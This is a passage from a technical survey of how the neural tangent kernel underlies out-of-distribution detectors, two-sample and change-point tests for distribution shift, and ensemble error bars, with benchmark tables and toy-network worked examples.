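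This is good evidence against the explanation, at least for small networks, but weaker evidence against gradients in general. All the gradient scores in their comparison measure the size of a gradient, and none checks whether its direction is similar to those of the training data's gradients. Igoe and colleagues leave open the possibility that gradients contain useful information that earlier methods failed to extract.

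GradNorm has also proved erratic. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests about 40 detection methods under common conditions. It separates near-OOD images, which resemble the training data and are hard to detect, from far-OOD images, which are easier. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near set includes photographs of objects from other classes, and the far set includes digits and textures. The table gives the AUROC for both groups.

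| Training data | Network | GradNorm, near / far | Largest class probability, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.549 / 0.576 | 0.880 / 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.701 / 0.691 | 0.803 / 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 0.728 / 0.843 | 0.833 / 0.901 |
| ImageNet, all classes | ResNet-50 | 0.730 / 0.903 | 0.760 / 0.852 |

GradNorm beats the baseline only on far-OOD images for the full ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it does little better than guessing. But Huang and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.931 on CIFAR-10, the best of the methods they tried, and three of their four OOD sets were also in the later benchmark's far group. One difference is that they used a ResNet-20, with about 0.27 million parameters, while the benchmark used a ResNet-18, with about 11 million.

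The probability term ranks images in much the same way as the largest class probability, which did well on the same network. The factorisation therefore suggests that the feature term caused the problem, presumably because many unfamiliar images had larger features than the familiar ones. On a different CIFAR-10 network, Igoe and colleagues found that the feature term raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.948 to 0.995. Whether familiar images have larger features seems to depend on the network, and the method provides no way to predict this.

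### How far training has moved an input

Instead of measuring one gradient, a detector can measure how far training has moved an input, which is hardly at all if its kernel values with the training data are near zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned this into a practical score. (This is a different Huang from the one behind GradNorm.)

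Write F(x) for the list of features that some layer computes for an input x. Each training step moves F(x) by an amount that depends on the kernel values between x and the training examples. Adding up the steps, and treating the kernel as constant, gives

‖F_end(x) − F_start(x)‖ ≈ ‖Σₘ K(x, xₘ) νₘ‖

where νₘ is the total push from training example m, and K is the kernel for the features at that layer. The right-hand side needs a kernel value for every training example. The left-hand side needs only the distance that the features have travelled, but it seems to require the untrained network, which people rarely keep.

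They got round this by observing empirically that the features of very different images all lie close to one point before training. Training then moves the features of familiar images away from that point, while those of most unfamiliar images stay near it. They call this point the feature space singularity and estimate it by feeding random noise to the trained network and averaging the features, because noise is about as unlike the training data as an image can be. An image's score is the distance between its features and this point, and a short distance means that the image is probably OOD.

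The basic score therefore requires one forward pass and no kernel values. The version in their experiments combines the distances from all the layers, after first altering each image slightly in the direction that increases the score. This alteration requires a gradient with respect to the image, not the parameters.

Their largest test used a ResNeXt-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, trained on 2.9 million photographs of celebrities. The detector had to pick out images of faces taken from video, which are generally of lower quality, and it reached an AUROC of 0.867. The next best detector, at 0.825, was the Mahalanobis detector, which measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average and adjusts for how much the features vary. Using the largest class probability gave 0.600. On smaller datasets the improvement over the Mahalanobis detector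 was often slight, such as 0.995 against 0.991 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. On bacterial DNA sequences, the method had an AUROC of 0.748 and the next best detector had 0.706.

For these results, the layer weights and the size of the image alteration came from a validation set that included 1,000 images from the same OOD source as the test. A detector in use might not have such images, so the absolute numbers are probably optimistic. The comparison with the Mahalanobis detector is still fair, because that detector had the same advantage. The false positive rates are measured at a threshold that accepts 80% of familiar inputs, so they can't be compared with an FPR95, which uses a threshold that accepts 95%.

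The NTK is used here as an explanation and is never computed for the large networks. The direct evidence for this explanation comes from LeNet, a small early convolutional network. While LeNet was learning handwritten digits, its features for digits moved faster than its features for clothing images, as the explanation predicts. The toy network from the first section shows why the claim covers only inputs of bounded size. If it trains on the input 1, its output at 300 moves about 300 times as far as its output at 1, so a detector that measures movement would treat 300 as extremely familiar.

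### The direction of a gradient

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compares a new input's gradient more directly with those of the training data. The method relies on NTK alignment, the tendency of the empirical kernel to become organised by class labels during training. In a well-trained classifier, kernel values are large for two images of the same class and small for two images of different classes, so if we sort the Gram matrix by class, the large values form blocks along the diagonal.

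This block structure makes a huge matrix easy to summarise. If the alignment were perfect, all images in a class would have the same gradient, and the training gradients would span at most one direction per class. GradPCA therefore replaces the training set with the average gradient of each class. A classifier has several outputs, so the method first reduces them to one number, such as the largest class score, and takes the gradient of that. It computes the class averages in one pass through the training data, subtracts the overall average from each, and builds a small table of the inner products between them. The eigenvectors of this table give the principal components, which are the directions along which the class averages differ most. By default, GradPCA keeps enough components to account for 99% of the variation.

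For a new image, the method computes the gradient g(x), subtracts the overall average ḡ, and finds how much of the result lies along the directions it kept:

score(x) = ‖P(g(x) − ḡ)‖ / ‖g(x) − ḡ‖

Here P is the projection onto those directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the space the directions span, and a low score means the image is probably OOD. Because the score is divided by the gradient's length, GradPCA does not depend on the size of the gradient, which made GradNorm erratic.

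In the toy network, the gradient of every positive input points along (1, 0, 1, 0). If all the training inputs are positive and we don't subtract the average, the input −1 has a score of 0, because its gradient is at right angles to that direction. The input 300 has a score of 1. GradPCA can detect only inputs whose gradients lie outside the space spanned by the training gradients.

For ImageNet, the table of inner products has a million entries, compared with more than 1.6 trillion in the Gram matrix for one output. Storing 1,000 class averages for every parameter of a ResNet-50 would still take about 100 gigabytes, so by default the method uses only the parameters of the last hidden layer. Seleznova and colleagues report that it processes more than 100 ImageNet images a second.

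They also prove a guarantee, which is rare in work on OOD detection. Suppose that the gradients of all familiar inputs lie exactly in a space of limited dimension. Then any input whose gradient has a part outside that space must be OOD, as long as the gradient varies continuously around that input. An input whose gradient lies inside the space may still be OOD, so the guarantee would certify −1 as OOD in the toy example but does not cover 300.

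Real gradients only roughly fit such a space, and the estimate of it contains errors. A second theorem allows for an error of size ε in the estimated covariance matrix, whose top eigenvectors define the space. It certifies an input as OOD if the square of its score, computed without subtracting the average, is below 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε), where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true matrix. This cut-off is 0.78 if ε is a tenth of λ, but it falls to zero if ε is a third of λ, and the theorem then can't certify any input. Eigenvalues tend to fall off steeply on real data, so λ may be very small. The theorem therefore probably guarantees little for an actual ImageNet classifier, though it does give a reason to expect the method to work.

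### The same test without gradients

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply principal component analysis to the features that enter the last layer instead of to gradients. These features require only a forward pass. The method finds the main directions of variation among the training features and measures how badly an image's features fit them. Plain principal components separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images poorly, so Fang and colleagues first transform the features with a kernel that isn't based on training dynamics. It scales each image's feature vector to length 1 and then measures similarity by a Gaussian function of distance. The scaling removes differences in the size of the features, which GradNorm is designed to use but which Fang and colleagues found harmful here. An exact calculation for ImageNet would need a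 matrix with 1.3 million rows, so they approximate the kernel with a limited number of random functions or selected training examples.

This method is a useful comparison for GradPCA because both look for a space that familiar inputs occupy. Seleznova and colleagues included an earlier version, CoRP, in their experiments. The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets. "Pretrained" networks were trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger and more general image collection, and then fine-tuned on the named data set. DICE is a detector that removes the less important weights before scoring an image.

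| Detector | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 0.940 (28%) | 0.821 (66%) | 0.902 (37%) |
| Kernel PCA on features (CoRP) | 0.954 (23%) | 0.788 (56%) | 0.787 (60%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.907 (43%) | 0.747 (62%) | 0.436 (81%) |
| DICE | 0.932 (28%) | 0.706 (84%) | 0.917 (29%) |
| Energy | 0.855 (58%) | 0.676 (78%) | 0.839 (57%) |
| Largest class probability | 0.821 (69%) | 0.617 (88%) | 0.715 (76%) |

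Ordinary features outperform gradients on CIFAR-100. On the pretrained ImageNet network, GradPCA has the higher AUROC, but kernel PCA wrongly accepts fewer OOD images at the 95% threshold. GradPCA clearly beats kernel PCA on the ImageNet network trained from scratch, but DICE, which doesn't use gradients, does slightly better still. GradPCA's strength is its consistency across settings, since it had the highest average AUROC over six combinations of network and data set. It also came first in a separate test with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters.

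GradPCA only partly answers Igoe and colleagues. It shows that the directions of gradients can support a good detector on ImageNet, which their experiments on the sizes of gradients did not address, but it does not show that gradients are necessary. The gradient for a layer's weights combines activity that the network computes anyway with sensitivities that follow from the weights and from which units are active. A well-designed detector that used features instead of gradients might do just as well. The comparison with kernel PCA can't settle this, because the methods differ in more than their inputs. For example, only GradPCA uses the training data's class labels.

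To explain why detectors rank differently from one benchmark to another, Seleznova and colleagues divided them into those that rely on a regular structure in the training data, such as GradPCA and Mahalanobis, and those that rely on abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of accuracy, they compared pairs of networks with similar accuracy, one pretrained and the other trained from scratch. Detectors that rely on structure tended to rank higher on the pretrained networks. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.907 with the pretrained network and 0.837 with the one trained from scratch. GAIA-Z, which detects abnormal patterns in gradients with respect to the image, had 0.640 with the pretrained network and 0.886 with the other. They suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that the second group of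 detectors depends on.

This could explain some contradictory findings about which detector is best, although the networks in each pair also differ in depth. It can't explain GradNorm's inconsistency, because the networks in GradNorm's own experiments and in the OpenOOD comparison had all learned only from the data set in question, with no general pretraining. GradNorm was still the best detector on CIFAR-10 in its own experiments and one of the worst in OpenOOD. Seleznova and colleagues did not include GradNorm in their comparison.

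### What a disturbance would have changed

*TULiP* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a thought experiment. Suppose someone had disturbed the network partway through training and then let training continue. The disturbed and undisturbed networks would end up giving nearly the same outputs on the training images, because training pushes both towards the right answers. But nothing would close the gap between their outputs on an image unlike any of these, so the size of the remaining gap is a measure of uncertainty.

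Nobody has to carry out the disturbance, because linearised training gives a limit on its effect. In a linearised network, two inputs with similar gradients respond to every training step in a similar way. If z is the new image, the gap at z can therefore exceed the gap at a training image x only by an amount that depends on the distance between their gradients:

gap at z ≤ C × minₓ ‖∇f(z) − ∇f(x)‖ + 2α + β

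The minimum is over the training images, α limits the size of the disturbance, and β limits the gap that remains on the training images at the end. For a network with one output, the squared gradient distance is K(z, z) + K(x, x) − 2K(z, x), so the bound depends on the NTK. It also detects a case that GradPCA misses. For a toy network trained on the input 1, the gradient distance from 1 to −1 is 2, and the distance from 1 to 300 is about 423.

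The factor C grows exponentially with the length of training after the disturbance, so the bound is useless as an error estimate. TULiP uses the bound only to identify which quantities matter, and fits the scale of the score on a small set of familiar images. It estimates each part of the squared distance without computing a gradient.

To estimate K(z, z), TULiP adds random noise to all the parameters and records how much the output changes, repeating this with ten sets of noise. The average squared change, divided by the variance of the noise, is approximately K(z, z). In the toy network at input 1, noise in w₁ and a₁ changes the output by approximately the sum of the two noise values. That sum has twice the variance of either value, which gives the correct kernel value of 2. TULiP estimates the average of K(x, x), which is a constant, from the familiar images.

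Comparing z with the training set through K(z, x) normally requires the training data. TULiP instead measures how the output at z changes when the parameters move a little further in the direction they took during training. That direction is a weighted sum of the training gradients, so its inner product with the gradient at z is a weighted sum of kernel values between z and the training images. In a linearised network, this inner product is also how far training moved the output at z, the same idea as the distance in Feature Space Singularity.

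The starting values of the parameters are usually unavailable, so TULiP uses their average instead, which is zero for ordinary weights. This weakens the connection to training. In a ReLU network without biases, the inner product of the gradient and the parameters is the output times the number of layers. In the toy network at input 1, for example, the output is 1 and the inner product is 2. The relation is only approximate in real networks, which have biases and other complications. But it suggests that part of what looks like information about the training set may just be the size of the class scores, which simpler detectors use directly.

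Finally, TULiP rescales the ten noisy predictions so that their spread matches the estimate, averages the resulting probabilities, and calculates the entropy of the average, which measures how evenly the probability is divided among the classes. High entropy means that the image is probably OOD. The procedure takes about a dozen forward passes per image.

Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on a small regression problem with an infinitely wide network, where they could calculate the true uncertainty exactly, and the bound followed it well. On ImageNet, OOD images had slightly larger gradients than familiar ones when measured by K(z, z) alone, the opposite of the assumption behind GradNorm. Both findings can hold because K(z, z) uses gradients of the class scores with respect to all the parameters, while GradNorm uses the gradient of a divergence with respect to the last layer only. Still,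 the difference suggests that the size of a gradient is not a dependable sign of familiarity in either direction. Adding the kernel term that stands in for the training set improved the AUROC on far-OOD images by more than 0.15.

TULiP's score uses the same calculation as the entropy of the network's ordinary prediction, but with noise added, so that entropy is the fairest baseline for the complete method. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, TULiP raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.784 for near-OOD images and from 0.862 to 0.889 for far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROCs were 0.894 and 0.923, compared with 0.549 and 0.576 for GradNorm. On CIFAR-100 and the 200-class version of ImageNet, TULiP's gains over plain entropy were less than 0.01.

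TULiP's theory assumes linearised training, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is not how practical networks train. They argue that a method with some theory behind it should work more reliably when conditions change, and they tested this on other ImageNet networks, including ViT-B/16 and VGG-16, an older classifier with about 138 million parameters. The results give some support. On the ResNet-50, the best far-OOD result came from ASH, a detector that removes most of a network's late-layer activity before scoring, with an AUROC of 0.957. On a version of the same network trained with a more modern recipe, ASH fell to 0.299, far worse than guessing, while TULiP fell only to 0.744, slightly below the 0.765 from simply using the largest class score.

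## Can the kernel tell that a whole sample of data has shifted?

Detectors that score one input at a time can miss a change in the mix of inputs. If a system for reading handwritten digits starts to receive far more 1s than before, each image still looks ordinary, and only the proportions of the digits have changed. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem: given a sample from a distribution p and another from a distribution q, decide whether p and q are the same. A test computes a number from the two samples and reports a difference if the number exceeds a threshold. The test's false-alarm rate, which researchers usually set at 5%, is the probability that it reports a difference when p and q are the same, and its power is the probability that it reports one when they differ.

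### Comparing two averages

A common choice for the number is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a kernel K, its square is

MMD² = average K(x, x′) + average K(y, y′) − 2 × average K(x, y)

where x and x′ run over the first sample, and y and y′ over the second. It is large when inputs resemble their own sample more than the other one. Because the NTK is an inner product of gradients, the formula reduces to a squared distance:

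MMD² = ‖ḡ_X − ḡ_Y‖²

Here ḡ_X and ḡ_Y are the average gradients over the two samples.

Different samples can have the same average gradient. In the toy network from the first section, the samples {1, 3} and {2, 2} have a squared MMD of 8 + 8 − 2 × 8 = 0, because for positive inputs the MMD depends only on the means. A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only for identical distributions. A finite network's NTK can't be characteristic when there are infinitely many possible inputs, because P averages can't distinguish all distributions.

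The usual alternative is a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between two inputs. It is characteristic, but it treats all regions of the data alike. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* shows that it can therefore need many samples when two distributions have the same clusters and differ only in the structure within each cluster. The standard calculation also uses every pair of inputs, as do newer variants that average the kernel values differently, such as the one in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025).

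### A short burst of training

Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, avoid the pairs by training a network very briefly. They start with an untrained network f that has one output, and use the loss

L = average f(y) − average f(x)

which falls as the outputs on the first sample rise above those on the second. Gradient descent for a short time t changes the parameters by approximately t(ḡ_X − ḡ_Y). The output at any input z therefore changes by

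change in f(z) ≈ t × [average K(z, x) − average K(z, y)]

The bracketed term is the witness function, which tends to be positive where the first sample is denser and negative where the second is. If we average the change over each sample and subtract one average from the other, we find that the gap between the two mean outputs grows by about t × MMD². Dividing this growth by t gives the test statistic.

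If the first sample in the toy network is {2} and the second is {1}, MMD² is 8 + 2 − 2 × 4 = 2. One step of size 0.01 raises w₁ and a₁ to 1.01, and the gap between the outputs grows from 1 to 1.0201. Dividing this growth by the step size gives 2.01, and a step of 0.001 gives 2.001. Cheng and Xie prove that the error is at most proportional to t, as long as the gradients and their rates of change are bounded. Long training would be useless here because this loss has no minimum and the outputs would grow without limit.

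The loss is a sum over examples, so the network can process them one at a time in a single pass. Computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the program only needs to store the network and the current example. Computing the kernel directly for two samples of a million inputs each would require about 2 × 10¹² kernel values. Computing MMD² does not require training, because it is exactly the squared length of the loss's gradient before training begins. Training lets the network evaluate the witness function at a new input without going back to the data.

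*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* derives a similar identity for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In its derivation, if the loss is based on a difference in means, the generated images come to minimise the MMD under the discriminator's NTK.

### Where to put the threshold

Two samples from the same distribution still have slightly different averages, so MMD² is almost never exactly zero. A permutation test measures how large it gets by chance. It pools the inputs, shuffles which sample each one belongs to, recomputes MMD², and repeats this a few hundred times. The 95th percentile of the results becomes the threshold for detecting a shift.

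With a network, every shuffle would require retraining, so Cheng and Xie split each sample in two. They train on one part, measure the gap in mean outputs on the other, and shuffle only the second part. The network's outputs on that part stay the same, so each shuffle requires new averages but no retraining. Because the network wasn't trained on the second part, the false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level whether or not the network behaves like its kernel. The kernel theory matters only for the test's power to detect a real shift. Cheng and Xie prove that the number of samples needed grows as one over the square of the true MMD², so halving MMD² quadruples that number.

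### How the test compares with others

Cheng and Xie first tried their test on 200 points from each of two Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions, using a network with 512 hidden units. When the means differed, the test had slightly less power than Gaussian MMD and Hotelling's T² test, a classical comparison of means. When the covariances differed, it matched Gaussian MMD, even though Gaussian MMD could use all the data without splitting it.

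A harder comparison used two samples of MNIST digits. One came from the whole data set, while 15% of the other came from a particular group of 1s. The table gives the power for different total numbers of training images across both samples. The linear-time version of Gaussian MMD saves computation by using only a small fraction of the pairs.

| Test | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
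| Gaussian MMD, all pairs | 62.0% | 93.2% | 99.6% | – | – | – |
| NTK test | 35.4% | 67.6% | 86.2% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian MMD, linear time | 7.0% | 10.8% | 12.6% | 16.0% | 24.4% | 36.4% |

The NTK test is much better than the other fast method but needs more data than the full Gaussian test. Cheng and Xie stopped the full test at 300 images because it was slow. The slowness presumably came from the many repetitions, since filling one kernel matrix for a few thousand small images takes about a second. Linear scaling is a convenience at this size and would matter much more with hundreds of thousands of inputs, which Cheng and Xie did not test.

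Gaussian MMD is not the best test for every change either. In *ASK-NN* (2026), with 250 points from each distribution, Gaussian MMD and Hotelling's test were best at detecting a shift in the mean, but a new nearest-neighbour test was best at detecting a change in variance.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart and check whether it succeeds on held-out data. Cheng and Cloninger (2022), in *Classification Logit Two-Sample Testing by Neural Networks for Differentiating Near Manifold Densities*, use the classifier's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, instead of counting correct answers. Cheng and Xie compared the logit test with their own on two problems in 10 dimensions, each with two clusters. In the first, a correlation between two coordinates appears with opposite signs in the two clusters, so its effects largely cancel. In the second,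 both clusters change in the same way. (SGD is plain stochastic gradient descent, and Adam is a version that adapts its step sizes.)

| Test | Opposite changes, 8,000 training points | Same change, 500 | Same change, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK test, one pass | 17.9% | 34.3% | 95.9% |
| Logit test, SGD, one pass | 34.6% | 18.3% | 97.3% |
| Logit test, SGD, ten passes | 100% | 52.2% | 100% |
| Logit test, Adam, one pass | 92.9% | 48.5% | 100% |

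On the first problem, the NTK test found the difference little more often than the 5% expected by chance, while a classifier with more training found it every time. Cheng and Xie acknowledge that the kernel may be unable to distinguish some distributions.

### Why more training finds more

Khurana, Cheng and Cloninger (2024), in *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis*, help to explain this result. They train with squared error, using a right answer of 1 for the first sample and −1 for the second. With unlimited data, the best possible output is (p − q)/(p + q), which is 1 where only p has data, −1 where only q does, and 0 where the two are equally dense. If the kernel stays constant, the gap in mean outputs after time t, in suitable units, is

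gap = Σ (1 − e^(−λt)) c²

where the sum runs over the kernel's eigenfunctions, λ is the eigenvalue, and c is the size of the ideal output's component along that eigenfunction. For short times, 1 − e^(−λt) is about λt, and the gap becomes t Σ λc², which is t × MMD² again.

Brief training therefore weights each part of the difference by its eigenvalue. A difference along a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 contributes a hundredth as much as an equally large one along a pattern with eigenvalue 1. With longer training, the two contributions become equal. If the whole difference has squared size S and lies along patterns with eigenvalues of at least λ, the gap must reach a level ε by training time (1/λ) log(S/(S − ε)). The opposite changes in the table probably lie along patterns with small eigenvalues, which contribute little after one pass at a small learning rate.

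But the proof also requires short training, because a real network's kernel changes as it learns, and the bound on the resulting error grows with time. Khurana and colleagues describe a balance between training long enough to detect the difference and stopping before the approximation fails. They tested a 20-dimensional version of the problem with opposite changes, using 6,000 training points and 1,000 test points from each distribution. Power rose over 15 passes through the data, and even networks with far fewer parameters than training points did fairly well.

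Jia, Nezhadarya and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Tests*, improve the kernel instead. They use a modified infinite-width NTK for convolutional networks, with cosines in the first layer, and give conditions under which it is characteristic. The kernel needs no training, so the test can use all the data. With a random-feature approximation, the computation grows linearly with the number of samples. They report that the test is competitive with trained kernels and classifiers at telling real MNIST digits from generated ones, and CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1, a later test set for the same ten classes. Each CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so NTK tests can work on real data of fairly high dimension.

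The evidence from finite networks is still small in scale. Cheng and Xie's digit network has about 79,000 parameters, and they used its kernel at random initialisation, before any training. Their test on a ResNet-50 with all of ImageNet would take about as much compute as one of the 90 passes in ordinary training, so compute doesn't explain the small scale. The weak results on the harder mixture are a better reason to doubt that this version of the test is worth scaling up.

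### Watching a stream of data

In change-point detection, inputs arrive one after another, and the aim is to detect a change quickly without many false alarms. Cheng and Xie tried their test on a motion-sensor recording of a person who switches from bending to throwing, with 54 measurements per frame. They compared a sliding window of 100 to 200 frames with an earlier block. The NTK and Gaussian MMD statistics both rose at the switch and stayed high, and both did better than Hotelling's test. They used only one recording, so we can't estimate from this result how often the method would fail.

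A window of fixed length forgets older evidence. The cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, adds evidence up over time, and *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) had already combined it with MMD. Gong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection*, use a network that keeps learning to separate recent data from a reference set. At each step they update

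Sₜ = max(Sₜ₋₁ + ηₜ − D, 0)

where ηₜ is the gap in mean outputs on held-out data and D is a small constant that pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing has changed. They raise an alarm when Sₜ passes a threshold b. With Cheng and Xie's loss, ηₜ averages zero before the change and about MMD² after it. The expected delay is then at most about b/(MMD² − D) plus the length of the window, if D and the training error are small enough. A longer window makes ηₜ more reliable but adds to the delay.

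Gong and colleagues simulated ten kinds of change in 100-dimensional data, with thresholds that allowed one false alarm every 5,000 steps on average. Their method detected nine of the ten faster than two earlier neural-network methods. It detected a shift in a Gaussian mean after 1,520 steps on average, compared with about 2,870 for each of the others. The exception was a change in covariance, which it detected after 1,218 steps, while the others took 1,112 and 1,194. However, these experiments used the logistic loss, and the NTK analysis covers only the simpler loss, so they support the method more than the kernel theory.

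The analysis also assumes that successive inputs are independent, which is false for video or motion recordings. *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) extends guarantees for a CUSUM based on MMD to some kinds of dependent data, but tests them only on synthetic data.

### A shift is not a loss of accuracy

A deployed classifier may be as accurate as before even when a test correctly reports that its inputs have changed. In the MNIST experiment, the second sample had extra 1s, all of them genuine MNIST images. Because 1s are among the easiest digits to recognise, a digit classifier's accuracy would probably have risen slightly. Accuracy can also fall when the MMD is exactly zero. If a bank changes its definition of fraud while its customers behave as before, a fraud detector can become less accurate, but the test won't detect this because it doesn't use the correct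 labels.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a problem. With enough data, a test will detect any difference its kernel can register, however small.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the representation. Cheng and Xie's kernel comes from a randomly initialised network with no connection to the deployed model, so it may pick up changes that the model ignores. Using the deployed network's gradients would partly link the test to the model. For any function of the form ∇f(z) · w, the means over the two samples differ by at most ‖w‖ × MMD, so a small MMD limits how far the linearised network's average output can move. But errors on individual inputs can grow while the average stays the same, and a large MMD does not imply that the outputs have moved.

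The distribution of CIFAR-10.1 is subtly shifted from that of CIFAR-10, although its creators tried to reproduce it. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) notes that classifiers often do consistently worse on CIFAR-10.1.

Some methods are designed to detect harmful shifts. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses one called Detectron, which builds its test around the deployed classifier and can work with fewer than 100 unlabelled inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a guarantee. Its test compares the averages of products of features, because these determine how much two linear functions of the features can disagree on average. If the new data pass, a model that fits the training data also has low error on the new data, provided that some function in the same class fits both. This condition depends on the correct labels,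 so unlabelled inputs can't confirm it. Labelling 400 of the new inputs would measure the accuracy directly, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points if the accuracy is about 90%.

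## How does the kernel turn into an error bar on a prediction?

Labelling a few hundred new inputs shows a network's average error, but anyone who acts on a single prediction needs to know how far off that prediction could be. Part of the possible error comes from noise in the data, which more training examples can't remove. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from having limited data. A Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel gives a formula for the epistemic uncertainty.

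### What the training data rule out

A Gaussian process begins with a prior, a distribution over the functions that seem possible before any data arrive. With mean zero and kernel K, the function's values at two inputs x and x′ have covariance K(x, x′). Keeping only the functions that pass through all the training answers gives the posterior. Its mean at a new input x is the kernel regression prediction K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y, and its variance is

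variance at x = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

The first term is the variance at x before training, and the second is how much the training data reduce it. The kernel values K(x, X) measure how closely x is tied to each training input, and the inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical training inputs don't count twice. The formula doesn't include the training answers Y, so the error bar depends only on which inputs the training set contains.

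If the toy network with two hidden units is trained only on the input 1, the second term is K(x, 1)²/K(1, 1). The last column adds a label-noise variance of 0.1 to the diagonal of K(X, X).

| New input x | K(x, x) | Reduction from training at 1 | Variance left | Variance left with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 180,000 | 180,000 | 0 | 8,571 |
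| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The gradient at −1 is orthogonal to the gradient at 1, so training at 1 leaves the variance at −1 unchanged at 2. The gradients at 2 and 300 point in the same direction as the gradient at 1, so the variance at both inputs falls to zero, however far they are from 1. If the label is noisy, however, the training example determines the slope of the function only approximately, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the output at 300, with a standard deviation of about 93.

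The same formula follows from a linearised network whose parameter changes are independent standard normal variables before training. Without noise, each training example fixes one linear combination of these changes, and the remaining variance of the prediction at x is the squared length of the part of ∇f(x) orthogonal to the span of the training gradients. GradPCA's score is based on a similar projection.

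*AdaptNTK* (2026) applies the formula with an empirical kernel to networks that predict the energy of atomic arrangements, and uses the variance to choose new training examples.

### Why ordinary ensembles disagree too little

Most people who want error bars from neural networks use a deep ensemble instead. They train several networks on the same data from different random starts and treat the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. If training is lazy and the networks are infinitely wide, each one ends up at

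f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the function that the network computed before training. The kernel and the labels are the same for every member, so the members can disagree only because of f₀. What remains of f₀ at x is the part that its values at the training inputs don't determine through the kernel.

This resembles a posterior, but its starting variance is wrong. An infinitely wide network's initial outputs do follow a Gaussian process, but its kernel is the last-layer kernel, not the full NTK. If we call the last-layer kernel L, and write Q for K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹, the variance of the ensemble is

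variance at x = L(x, x) − 2 Q L(X, x) + Q L(X, X) Qᵀ

where Qᵀ is Q turned from a row into a column. Replacing L by K would turn this into the Gaussian-process formula. In a very wide version of the toy network, half of K(−1, −1) comes from the output weights, so an ensemble trained at 1 would have half the posterior variance at −1, and error bars about 29% too short. The difference can be much larger in deep networks. In an infinitely wide ReLU network with ten layers of weights and no biases, the last layer supplies only a tenth of K(x, x).

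He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, correct this by adding the missing randomness to each member. They draw a second set of random parameters, set its last layer to zero and call the result θ*. The member's output becomes

f(x) + δ(x), where δ(x) = ∇f₀(x) · θ*

The function δ stays fixed while f trains. At infinite width it is independent of f₀, and its covariance is the part of the NTK that comes from the earlier layers. The sum f + δ therefore starts with covariance K. Adding δ doesn't change the gradients, because δ doesn't depend on the trained parameters. After training with squared error, each member is a random sample from the posterior. To allow for noisy labels, He and colleagues also add random noise to each member's training labels and penalise movement away from the starting parameters.

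At infinite width, the corrected ensemble provably has at least as much variance as an ordinary one, which in turn has at least as much as an ensemble in which only the last layer trains. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) makes the related point that methods which put a Bayesian model on the last layer alone underestimate epistemic uncertainty, because they ignore the earlier layers. The extra variance helps if the ordinary ensemble was overconfident, but otherwise it makes good predictions look doubtful.

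On a one-dimensional problem with 20 training points, He and colleagues found that with the correction, networks with two hidden layers of 512 units reproduced the exact posterior variance, while ordinary ensembles were overconfident away from the data. Their largest data set, used to predict delays, contained 700,000 flights from 2008 in date order. Each network had four hidden layers of 100 units and about 30,000 parameters. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on flights just after the training period but better on later flights.

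For classification, they trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and tested them on a mixture of MNIST digits and NotMNIST, a set of images of letters. The corrected ensembles had an error rate about 0.2 percentage points higher on the digits. On the mixture, where every answer for a letter counted as wrong, the corrected ensembles had over 15% lower error than the alternatives on inputs classified with at least 60% confidence. With a ten-layer convolutional network of 100 channels per layer, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers as well, the correction made no clear difference to the errors among confident predictions.

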